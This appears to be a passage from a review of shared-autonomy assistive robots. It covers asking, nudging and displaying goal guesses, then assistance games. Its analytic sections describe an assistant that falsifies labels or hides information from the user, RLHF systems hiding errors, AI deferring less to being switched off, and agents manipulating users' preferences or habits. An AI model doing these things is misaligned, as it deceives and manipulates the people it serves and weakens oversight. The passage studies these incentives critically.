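The calculations above assume that the agent has to choose now, but it can often wait, and the user may reveal the goal before it matters. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, account for this in a problem where a worker walks to one of several workstations and a robot has to bring the right tool. A question has value only while the worker's path still fits more than one station and the robot would have to act differently for each.

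In one example, a teammate's path can leave two destinations indistinguishable for up to five steps. If the robot has to choose between routes from step 4 onwards, a question may help at steps 4 and 5. If the robot doesn't have to choose until step 7, it should never ask, because the teammate's path will have shown the destination by then.

Five steps is the worst case, but on average the teammate's path rules out the wrong destination after two or three, depending on where they are going. Macke and colleagues call this average the expected divergence point and use it to estimate how much a question would lower the expected cost of the robot's plan. The robot asks its best question only if that reduction exceeds the question's cost.

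They tested the rule in 100 simulated layouts with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. The robot could ask whether the worker's goal was among any set of stations. Each question carried a base penalty of 0.5 steps, plus a further penalty for each station it named. With no per-station penalty, the rule performed about as well as simpler methods. As that penalty rose, the rule did much better than the simpler methods, and it asked 23% fewer questions at a per-station penalty of 0.5 than at zero.

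The calculation took several hours per layout, but the robot could do it in advance. A bigger obstacle for assistive use is the assumption that the worker always takes a shortest path and always answers truthfully over a perfect channel. Because of this assumption, the robot sets a station's probability to zero as soon as the worker makes a move that isn't on a shortest path to it. With a sip-and-puff tube, one slip could permanently rule out the cup the user wants.

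### Why hindsight optimisation never gathers information

Hindsight optimisation, the method that averages the cost of each movement over the possible goals, would never ask a question even if the robot had a voice. To see why, compare it with full planning, in which the agent works out the lowest expected cost V from its belief b:

V(b, s) = min_a [ cost(b, s, a) + Σ P(y | b, s, a)·V(b_y, s′) ]

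Here b_y is the belief after response y, and s′ is the next situation. An action that produces informative responses sharpens beliefs, which lowers future costs. This reduction can offset the immediate cost of asking a question.

Hindsight optimisation replaces V(b_y, s′) with the average cost of finishing the task once the goal is known, weighted by b_y. But updated beliefs always average out to the current belief:

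Σ P(y)·b_y(g) = b(g)

If the next situation doesn't depend on the response, the response doesn't affect the calculation. The plan is already based on knowing the goal one step from now, so any effort spent learning it appears wasted.

Suppose the hand is directly between the cups, the user is resting, and the penalty is 0.1 for each step of waiting and 10 for a wrong grasp. Hindsight optimisation assumes the goal will be known after the next step, so it estimates a penalty of 0.1 for waiting and 3 for asking. It waits, then makes the same comparison at the next step and waits again. A full planner would account for the fact that a resting user reveals nothing, so waiting would only postpone the same choice. It would ask immediately, at an expected penalty of 3.2.

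Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because they assume that users provide input all the time, so the system gets information without trying to gather it. They cite work on similar problems in which the shortcut performed about as well as methods that do gather information. In the earlier *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell also say that users would probably be frustrated if the system treated them as an oracle to consult.

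The first reason is sound for someone steering freely with a joystick. It is weaker for someone using a breath tube, whose commands have long gaps between them, and it doesn't hold at all in horizontal mode. Frustration is a drawback to weigh against the benefit of asking, but a method that rules out questions leaves no way to compare the two.

Full planning also has a serious problem, because the plan has to branch on every possible response. If the user can respond in five ways at each step, ten steps produce nearly ten million response sequences, and the agent has to find the best action at every step of each one.

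Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, use a cheaper approximation. Their planner keeps the belief fixed while it looks ahead, but adds a bonus for actions that should change it:

bonus = β · E[ Σ |b_next(g) − b(g)| ]

For the two cups at even odds, the expected change is 0.8 in vertical mode and 0 in horizontal mode, so with a large enough β the agent would switch modes. At a belief of 0.9 the expected change is still 0.29, although one command can't improve the decision there, so the bonus has the same flaw as counting bits. Chen and colleagues prove that their method is close to optimal planning on all but a limited number of steps, but that limit grows with the number of situations and actions, and a reach for a cup takes only a few dozen commands.

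Their example is a robot car that needs to change lanes. If it waits, the driver in the next lane keeps a steady speed, and the car learns nothing about whether that driver would make room. If it starts to move over when the cars are very close, the other driver has no time to react, and participants said this felt unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the bonus by the probability that a careful human expert would take the same action in that situation. They learned these probabilities from 160 simulated encounters in which one experimenter drove the robot car and ten participants took turns playing aggressive and conservative drivers.

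In preliminary simulations, the bonus made the car more efficient than a planner that didn't explore, and the expert's example made it safer. An assistive robot could similarly learn from a carer when not to ask a question, such as while someone is swallowing.

### What an interruption costs

The penalty of 3 for a question was an assumption, and the choice between nudging and asking is sensitive to it. If the penalty for a wrong grasp is 10, asking beats nudging only when the penalty for a question is below 1.8.

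Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure this cost. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each memorised ten words, walked to a workstation and wrote the words down with a pen that a robot brought them. Each person did one trial without a question, then 15 in which the robot asked them on the way where they were going. The questions varied in wording and timing, and in how far the person was from the robot.

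The robot's questions hardly affected memory. People recalled 75.3% of the words when it asked nothing and, on average, 74.9% to 75.8% when it asked, depending on the kind of question. Only one of 27 comparisons was significant, which is about what chance would produce. Yet people rated the robot significantly less helpful whenever it asked something, whatever the wording, timing or distance. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away, or when it asked "What station are you going to?" rather than a yes-or-no question.

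The fall in helpfulness may have more to do with the experiment's setup than with asking questions. A hidden operator controlled the robot and always brought the right pen, whatever the person answered, so people never saw a question prevent a mistake. The trial without a question always came first, so fatigue or boredom could explain part of the difference. But answering took about five seconds of ordinary speech, whereas a person with a breath tube has to stop steering to answer.

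Even so, how often the robot should ask depends on what c includes. If c measures only lost performance, it was close to zero here and the robot should ask freely, but if it also includes how people feel about being interrupted, the robot should ask less often. It should probably include those feelings, because someone who finds the questions irritating may switch the assistance off and lose all of its benefits.

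Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is nearby, even if it may not need the answer, rather than risk having to ask from further away. That conflicts with Macke and colleagues' rule of asking only when the answer could change what the robot does. For an arm mounted on the user's own wheelchair, the distance never changes, so the robot can wait to ask.

### Asking when unsure, or only when nearly sure

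Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that decides for itself when to ask. The person first states a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then the two take turns. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. The robot asks a question when

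H(b) > C_q(t) · log n

where n is the number of dishes under consideration. The interruption cost C_q is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking several in a row. To choose the question, the robot estimates how much each candidate would reduce the entropy on average. "Warm or chilled?" is a good one if the remaining options are oatmeal and a parfait.

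This rule differs from the value-of-information rule in two ways. First, it ignores how bad a mistake would be, so raising the penalty for a wrong grasp from 10 to 100 would not make a robot any readier to ask. Second, because log n is the largest entropy that n goals can have, the rule sets a threshold on entropy as a share of its maximum. If a robot's belief is split evenly between two dishes, its entropy is 100% of the maximum when those are the only two on its list, but 20% when the list has 30. With C_q at 0.5, it would ask in the first case but not the second, although it is equally uncertain in both.

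Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated interactions, averaging 22.7 steps, in which the person never made a mistake. When the robot had no list of recipes, questions reduced its wasted steps from 4.9 to between 3.1 and 4.1, depending on the language model, at a cost of about two questions per meal. The share of steps at which its best guess was right rose from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%. (They also report that the last wrong guess came 6% to 7% of the way through, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that was wrong at more than a fifth of the steps.)

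In a second set of simulations, the robot had a list of 30 recipes. These simulations included the earlier method of steering people to critical decision points, so they are the closest thing to a direct comparison of nudging and asking.

| Robot | Wasted steps without questions | Wasted steps with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steers to critical decision points, ignores stated preferences | 2.12 | not tested |
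| Uses preferences and the recipe list | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Uses preferences, the recipe list and example action sequences | 0.12 | 0 |

The robot in the last row did best, but the questions don't explain its lead over the steering robot. Both had the recipes and the example sequences, and the one that knew the person's preferences wasted only 0.12 steps before it had asked anything. None of the studies discussed here compares an agent that nudges with one that asks when both have the same information. Until someone runs that comparison with people who use a head array or a breath tube, the choice between nudging and asking rests on calculations like the one for the two cups.

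Casper, the assistive system that interprets a scene with vision-language models, instead waits until its predictions agree before checking its guess with the user. Liu and colleagues chose this because checking a premature guess would interrupt and frustrate the user.

A question can still be worth asking when the agent is nearly sure. If its belief is 0.9 and a wrong grasp carries a penalty of 100, an answer reduces the expected penalty by 8, while asking adds 3. Casper carries out whole actions by itself, such as pouring a jar of pasta, so its mistakes can be serious. But Casper doesn't ask at even odds, when the same question would reduce the expected penalty by 48.

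An agent that can only propose a single action is partly justified in staying silent, because its questions provide little information. If ten actions are equally likely, the answer to "Shall I pick up the apple?" is "no" nine times out of ten and provides only 0.47 bits on average. Asking whether the target is among the five objects on the left would provide a full bit, so an agent that can ask about groups has reason to ask much earlier.

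### Showing the guess

A display lets the user correct the agent without answering anything. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people steered a robot arm to four objects while wearing an augmented-reality headset. A third saw no information about the robot's plans. Another third saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal whenever that object's probability passed 50%. The rest saw the sphere and also images of the gripper along the robot's intended path.

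| Display | Share of the movement without user input | Predictability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 |

Only the display that showed both goal and path differed significantly from no display. This makes sense if people worry more about what the arm will do next than about which object the robot has chosen. An arm that swings away from the right object to stay within its joint limits looks as if it has made a mistake, and a sphere around the object doesn't explain the movement. With nine people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the sphere alone.

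Brooks and Szafir treat reduced steering as acceptance of help, but it also gives an agent trying to infer the goal fewer commands to learn from. The display may make up for that by making silence more informative. In the earlier example, watching for objections for one step provided only 0.21 bits, because 40% of users stayed silent while the hand moved towards the wrong cup. If a display made the mistake so obvious that only 10% stayed silent, the same step would provide 0.53 bits, as much as a nudged command. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured how much people steered, not how quickly they caught a wrong guess.

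### Users who signal on purpose

All these calculations treat the user's habits as fixed, but people learn how an assistant responds and change what they do. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people, most of them students, used arrow keys to move a spiked ball around a screen and pop drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in under a second. Each person played once with direct control, once with the assistant supplying half of the movement, and once with the assistant supplying all of it. In the last version, the keys affected only the assistant's estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

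People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance, and they pressed the keys least when the agent did all the moving. With direct control, they described detailed strategies such as "going along diagonals". With half the movement assisted, many described aiming at clusters of bubbles and leaving the precise steering to the agent. In a second study, in a public place, people managed to pick up a cup with a robot arm by correcting for "assistance" that pulled it towards the wrong goals.

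Such corrections can mislead an agent. Someone who steers above the upper cup to counteract a downward pull may appear to want whatever is on the shelf above it. We would also expect this from Aronson and Short's control-theoretic analysis, in which the user of a hedging robot is really steering a hidden set point.

Users can also help by adapting. A user who notices that the robot becomes useful after the first vertical command may start every trip in vertical mode and avoid beginning with a detour. If that lowers the detour rate from 8% to 2%, only 4% of first commands are misleading. If a wrong grasp has a loss of 100, relying on the command then has an expected loss of 1 + 4 = 5, the same as asking. The command is now almost an answer to a question, because the user sends it to show the robot what they want.

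It isn't clear how readily people do this. Mannem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working in a team did not choose routes that would make their destination clear to a partner. The bubble players had an advantage because the ball reacted to every key press, so they could see at once what worked. A user whose robot nudges and then pauses may need many more trips, or a short explanation, to learn which commands are informative.

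## When an assistant that shares the user's goal would still hide information

If a user starts every trip in vertical mode because the robot responds well to it, she is choosing commands partly for their effect on the robot's belief. Assistance games are a way to analyse this mutual adjustment. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows. The assistant therefore has no goal of its own, but it has to infer what she wants from her behaviour.

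Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Earlier methods for learning a reward function from behaviour assumed that the person was simply acting well according to their own goals. In an assistance game, the human may accept a lower reward now if her action teaches the assistant something that increases the reward later. This teaching follows from maximising the shared reward, so nobody has to program it in. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that to teach a robot optimally, a person has to think about how it learns as well as about the task, which can be harder than just doing the task well.

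Early analyses assumed that the human and the assistant could both see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. At each step, the human and the assistant choose actions a_H and a_A, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where s is the state and θ is the human's preferences, which only she knows. Each then gets a possibly incomplete observation of the new state.

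A policy is a rule that picks a player's next action based on everything the player has seen and done. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns more on average. A best response is the policy that earns the most with one particular partner, who may be playing badly.

### What counts as interference

Some of the assistant's actions affect what the human sees. An action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation.

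One observation is at least as informative as another if some random function can turn the first into the second without knowing the state. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because the sharp one can be blurred to produce the copy, and the blurring can't be reliably undone.

Because the definition requires the same effect on the world, it excludes ordinary trade-offs, as when a robot arm has to reach past one cup to get another and blocks the user's view of the first. The definition doesn't account for what the user already knows, so hiding a fact she has already seen can count as interference even though she loses nothing.

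### A false choice that reveals a real preference

In one of the paper's examples, a human wants to run a job on a computing cluster and can choose between two machines. Some machines use graphics processors (GPUs) and others use ordinary processors (CPUs), which may be Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether the machine is GPU or CPU and a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

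Suppose both machines now on offer are CPU machines, one of each brand. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. But the assistant can alter the display to make one look like a GPU machine, and her choice then reveals the preference it needs to learn. The assistant is then replacing a true description with a false one, which goes further than withholding an observation.

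For the first job, she earns 1 if she gets her favourite brand of CPU and 0 if she gets the other. For the later job, she earns 10 if the assistant picks the type she prefers and 0 if it doesn't. Emmons and colleagues don't say how likely each preference is. If all are equally likely, the average rewards are:

| What happens | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
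| The assistant shows a false GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the real machines and she states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the false display, she doesn't know which brand she is choosing, so she gets her favourite half the time. On average, she loses half a point on the first job and gains five on the later one. If the assistant already assigns probability p to her preferring one type, where p is at least 0.5, she earns an average of 1 + 10p with the true display and still 10.5 with the false one. Interference is therefore the best response unless p is above 0.95.

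The calculation assumes that the human acts naively. When her choice can't change the state of the world, she chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and won't give up reward to send a message. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the human doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change this, because she has the information that the assistant lacks.

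### Signalling and speaking

A human who plays optimally can signal her preference through her choice of machine. If both sides understand that choosing machine 1 means "I prefer GPUs" and choosing machine 2 means "I prefer CPUs", the true display also earns 10.5 and the assistant has no reason to falsify it. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore which machine she wants to follow a code that the two had somehow agreed on.

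*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies how a human can signal by choosing among moves that are equally good for the task. In the earlier example with a third cup directly to the right, a user who wants the upper cup can signal this way by choosing between "up" and "right".

If the assistant expects no signalling, pressing "right" favours the third cup by at most 2 to 1, so if its belief in that cup started below one third, it stays below one half. In their block-building example, a robot in this position completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. If the assistant instead expects people to pick the clearer of two good moves, it can conclude from "right" that the person wants the third cup, because someone who wanted the upper cup would have pressed "up".

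Researchers disagree about whether people behave like this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects signals gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But if a user who wants the upper cup picks between the two moves at random, they will press "right" half the time, and the robot will then be confident of the wrong cup.

People and assistants might also learn a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning rules for a human and an assistant who play a simple assistance game repeatedly. Over a long run, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

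In the cluster example, the worst-case guarantee is 63% of 10.5, or 6.6, barely more than the 6 that the pair can earn without any code. Real pairs may do much better. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning rule and the assistant to see the reward after every round.

The simpler solution is to let the human say what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can share everything they privately know, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the human acts naively and assumes the assistant is honest, and the assistant never interferes. Sharing everything also makes the game easier to solve, because it becomes a planning problem for a single decision-maker.

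The theorem assumes that sending messages doesn't lower the score. In the table, stating the preference scores only half a point more than the false display, so if answering a question took away more than half a point, interference would score higher. Emmons and colleagues say their example is meant for assistants with many decisions to make, where asking each time would be cumbersome. It would also be cumbersome for someone who has to answer through a breath tube.

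### When the assistant knows more

A second incentive to hide information arises when the assistant has private information. For example, suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for GPUs. The assistant can see which of the ten versions are compatible with her other software. It can't tell her which ones are, but it can remove versions from the list. She earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

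If she sees every available version, she has to guess, and under the odds in the paper's formalization she succeeds about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she always succeeds. The assistant therefore hides entries in every optimal pair, even though the human is also playing optimally. She doesn't need to know any code, because she can pick anything on the list she is shown.

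The same assistant will reveal its own failures if the user can use the information. In another example, it installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user earns 1 by running an experiment if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run the experiment and earns 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and averages 0.5, so the assistant turns logging on.

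Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings. A system trained that way can gain by hiding errors, because it maximises the rating rather than the human's actual reward. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, treats both problems in the same framework.

The second incentive disappears if the human can infer from her own observations everything the assistant observes, or if the assistant can send her messages freely. In either case, at least one optimal pair has no interfering actions, though others may have some.

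A message helps only if the human acts on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket its operator can't see. Fetching an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value of fetching the item is +49 to her, and she would let the robot continue even if it asked her to step in. Since asking would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, the robot goes ahead without asking.

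If she understood that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, she would stop it, and asking would be worthwhile. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that more communication never lowers the shared payoff in optimal play, but that a limited channel can make an AI system defer to the human less often about being switched off.

### Why hiding information can seem to help

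A single decision-maker never does worse on average with more information, because she can ignore it. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, since the human does better when entries are missing.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. On its own, a shortened list reveals less about which versions are available. But if the human knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, she can infer that every remaining version is compatible, which she could never learn from the full list. So the assistant's policy doesn't count as interference, even though the single act of removing versions does.

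They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair without policy-level interference. The proof takes an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy interferes and replaces that policy with the more informative one. The human can then blur what she sees by applying the function F, and act exactly as before. The reward is the same, so the interference wasn't needed.

This argument relies on the human changing her policy to suit the assistant's. In the cluster example, she keeps acting naively, so the assistant's best response interferes at both levels.

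### Human error

The third incentive comes from the human's mistakes, and it can arise even if neither player has private information. For example, suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. She follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the two settings are closer in value.

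| What she reads | Difference in value, as she sees it | Chance of a mistake | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 or 1 | 0.1% or 27% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because she sometimes learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters, and under the model's assumptions she then chooses carelessly. The manual's length doesn't contribute to this result because the model doesn't include it, though Emmons and colleagues also make the sensible suggestion that a long manual is easier to misread.

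The advantage depends on how reliable she is. With these values, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. In general, extra information helps very error-prone people, or at least does them no harm. Very reliable people do slightly better without it, as long as it concerns only how much better the best option is. (The paper prints the second result with its inequality reversed, but the proof and the example support this version.)

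A simulation combines human error with private information. Each of five products has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from her, but can't tell her anything. She then picks from the visible products according to the Boltzmann model.

Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for her. When the human was more reliable, hiding too many products made less use of what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the reward. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding.

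The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate directly:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random, assistant sees all five | Human picks perfectly, assistant sees none | Human picks perfectly, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Here "perfectly" means that she always picks the visible product with the highest first quality. In the last column, hiding two or three products is best, but if the two players could pool what they know, they would average 1.48. The simulated human also does not consider why products are missing. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

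### What carries over to nudges

A contextual nudge isn't observation interference, because switching to vertical mode or moving the hand changes the state of the world, and the user can see the new mode and position. The theorems therefore don't show that an optimal assistant would ever need to nudge.

The reason for acting is similar, though. A user who presses "right" for either cup and the human who picks her favourite CPU both make a sensible choice that doesn't reveal what the assistant needs to know. In both cases, the assistant can accept a small immediate loss to set up a choice that does. If users could state their goal without effort, a nudge would reveal nothing new. A nudged user chooses between real options, since "up" moves the hand up, whereas the human on the cluster had no GPU machine to choose.

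A robot could still interfere through its screen. If it switched modes but left the old mode on display, that would be interference, because it could have made the same switch and shown it. In the experiment described earlier, people gave less input when they could see the robot's belief, so a robot could get more commands by turning that display off. This would also be interference if we count the robot's belief as part of the state. It would often do more harm than good, since users would also be slower to notice a wrong guess.

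### Interference or deception

Emmons and colleagues say "interference" instead of "deception" because the human can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. To have such beliefs, she has to know how the game works and either know the assistant's policy or have well-calibrated expectations about it. If the assistant keeps learning, she also has to know how it updates. Under these conditions, interference makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her on average.

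Suppose the user knows that only a share q of the GPU machines she sees are real. If she prefers GPUs, choosing the machine labelled "GPU" earns her 0.5 + 0.5q on average, and choosing the other earns 0.5. Her choice therefore still reveals her preference as long as some of the labels are true, so the assistant can learn from the false display even when she knows exactly what it is doing.

But the difference between the two options shrinks as false labels become more common. Under the Boltzmann model she then makes more mistakes, and if every label is false she has no reason to follow them. The trick therefore works best on someone who trusts the display completely and doesn't know that a label may be false. She believes she is getting a GPU machine when she isn't, and most people would call that deception even though the assistant is acting for her benefit.

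Few users of an assistive robot could describe its policy, especially if it changes with each software update. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about interference and let them override it. That would bring users closer to the knowledge the theory assumes, but a false label would no longer reveal anything about the user's preference if the assistant said it was false.

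## The case for and against steering people in order to read them

An agent that uses a contextual nudge is still influencing someone to make their behaviour reveal more about what they want, even though it doesn't deceive them as a false label would. That person may depend on the robot to eat or drink.

### Does the robot's move count as a nudge?

Gopinath and colleagues took the word "nudge" from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, a nudge is any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives". Mongin and Cozic (2018) point out in *Rethinking nudge* that a footnote in the book allows nudges to require a little mental effort. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Gopinath and colleagues' version is stricter,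 because it doesn't let a nudge make the alternatives any more costly.

Whether their robot passes depends on what we count as an option. Suppose it switches from horizontal to vertical mode in the two-cup example:

| What counts as an option | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|
| Reaching either cup | Both cups stay within reach |
| The next movement | "Up" and "down" replace "left" and "right" |
| Doing anything at all | Impossible until the robot finishes its turn |

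The switch easily passes the test for the user's choice of cup but does less well for their choice of movement. A user who was about to press "right" now has to switch back first, which takes one breath in a loop of three modes but can take six presses on the head array. For movements, the switch therefore fails the strict version of the test and may fail the original version.

The turn itself fails both versions, because the user cannot interrupt it and can avoid it only by never pausing for long, which deprives them of the rest that turn-taking was meant to provide. More accurately, the robot briefly takes control and then leaves the user in a situation it has nudged. A mode switch that the user requests with a button has neither problem.

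Defenders of nudging often reply that nobody can present choices neutrally. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) sets out this argument, drawing on Sunstein. The argument applies well to the start of a trip, when some mode has to be active and it might as well be the one that reveals what the person wants, but it doesn't justify taking over partway through.

Ordinary assistance restricts people too. Aronson and Short show that hindsight optimisation, acting without the user's own command added, never makes a movement if another would be better for every goal on the list. If both cups are to the right, moving left is worse for both, so the assistance will never move left, whatever the user does. Someone who wants to back away from a hot cup can't do it through the assistance, whereas a nudge at least gives control back afterwards.

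*Nudge* also contains a second definition, in which a nudge works on real people but a perfectly rational person would ignore it. Mongin and Cozic show that neither definition implies the other. The robot's nudge doesn't fit the second definition, because it works through the user's sensible response to the new mode. An irrational response would make the command less informative. So the common complaint that nudges exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning doesn't apply here. The objections that do apply concern control, the burden on the user, and error.

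### The argument for nudging

The case for letting an assistive robot nudge its user rests on four premises:

1. The agent has no aim but the user's.
2. Knowing the goal sooner lets it give better help.
3. The nudge removes no option and costs little.
4. The user would agree to it.

If all four hold, it is hard to see what anyone could object to. Each of them can fail without the others failing.

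### Whose aim the agent serves

The first premise is true by definition in an assistance game, but a real robot pursues whatever objective its designers wrote. Gopinath and colleagues' agent seeks information without checking whether that information would improve its help, so it can make the user work to provide information that won't change what it does.

The planning method can also be used against the person whose goal it infers. Ghose and colleagues present it as a strength that one planner works with both a cooperative cook and a hider whose goal is "intentionally hidden from the robot". Replacing a task cost that favours widely useful cooking steps with one that favours closeness to the hider makes the robot pursue a person instead of helping one.

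So whether the user can trust the agent depends on who sets the task and who sees the resulting belief about what the user wants. A care home could use the arm's records to see which residents reach for the wine and which avoid their pills. A passive record would often show the same things, but nudging also draws out information earlier than the person would have given it, including about things they considered and then rejected. The earlier advice to process gaze and brain signals on the device and then delete them should therefore apply to the belief too.

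### When it pays to make people predictable

Agents that learn over weeks pose a subtler threat to the first premise. Suppose a user wants the upper cup on 60% of days and the lower one on 40%. An agent guessing at the start of each trip can be right at most 60% of the time. If it could shift the user's habit to 90% and 10%, it would be right 90% of the time, and the entropy at the start of a trip would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.47. It might cause this shift by helping more slowly on trips to the lower cup. If the designers reward it for accurate predictions or short trips, training could favour this behaviour even though nobody intended it.

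Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods model a person as having one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues let the reward function R_θ depend on the person's state of mind θ, which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each action.

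Their main example is a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but at +100 once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up his ratings at each moment, the first showing loses 100 and every later one gains 100, so converting him gives the highest total if there are more than two steps. Judging everything by his initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. An assistive robot that always followed the preferences it recorded in its first week would similarly hold back someone whose abilities and wishes changed during rehabilitation.

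Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each one either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. They also show that the mathematics can't always separate good influence from bad. The same numbers that describe converting Bob could also describe a robot encouraging someone to use their weaker hand, which could look desirable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such questions.

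Gopinath and colleagues' robot has no incentive of this kind, because it looks only one command ahead and its model contains no way for a nudge to change what the user wants. But the effect could arise without an incentive. If an agent learns its starting belief from past behaviour, it will help sooner with whatever the user chose before, which makes that choice easier and therefore more common. Carroll and colleagues also warn that having a system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

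Gopinath and colleagues note that work on the ethics of nudging by robots has concentrated on social robots. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022), for example, treats persuasive robots' effect on people's preferences as a problem of manipulation. A robot arm may also change people's preferences, without persuading anyone, just by making one option easier every day.

### When a nudge makes the agent confidently wrong

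The second premise holds only if the agent learns the right goal. Suppose that when the robot starts a trip in vertical mode, a user tends to raise the hand first because the hand blocks their view of the lower cup. They do this on 80% of trips to the lower cup, and always press "up" for the upper one. Left alone, they would drive right first and adjust the height near the cups, where the agent would interpret "up" and "down" correctly.

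The agent nudges the user into vertical mode, sees "up" and raises its belief in the upper cup to 0.9, although the correct figure is 0.56. When the user then switches to horizontal mode and steers right, the agent takes 80% of the control and, 44% of the time, lifts the hand towards a cup the user doesn't want. Without the nudge, the agent would have stayed undecided and given no help. That would have been slower, but the user wouldn't have had to fight the robot.

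The fact that passive inference relies on the same user model is only a partial defense of nudging, because in this example the nudge does more than bring the error forward. It prompts the command at the point in the trip where the model is least accurate. A better defense is that nudging lets the agent check its model. At even odds, the agent expects half of the first commands after a nudge to be "down", but this user presses "down" only 10% of the time. Ten nudges would produce at most one "down" about 1% of the time if the model were right, and 74% of the time with this user. The agent can't tell from such a result whether the user prefers the upper cup or just likes to lift the hand first, but it can tell that its assumptions are wrong and stop nudging.

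### The feeling of being in control

What counts as better help also depends on what we measure. Researchers usually measure time, errors and mode switches, but people also value their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to a can with a joystick. The agent's share of control over the arm's direction varied from 0% to 100%. The agent was given the target, so it could not pick the wrong one, and the arm moved only when the person pushed the stick. Even so, people's ratings of their own control fell as the agent's share rose.

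People tended to feel less in control when their paths were shorter (the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52). The agent's share of control affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. The trade-off isn't strict, since some trials with a lot of assistance combined a nearly direct path with an agency rating above neutral.

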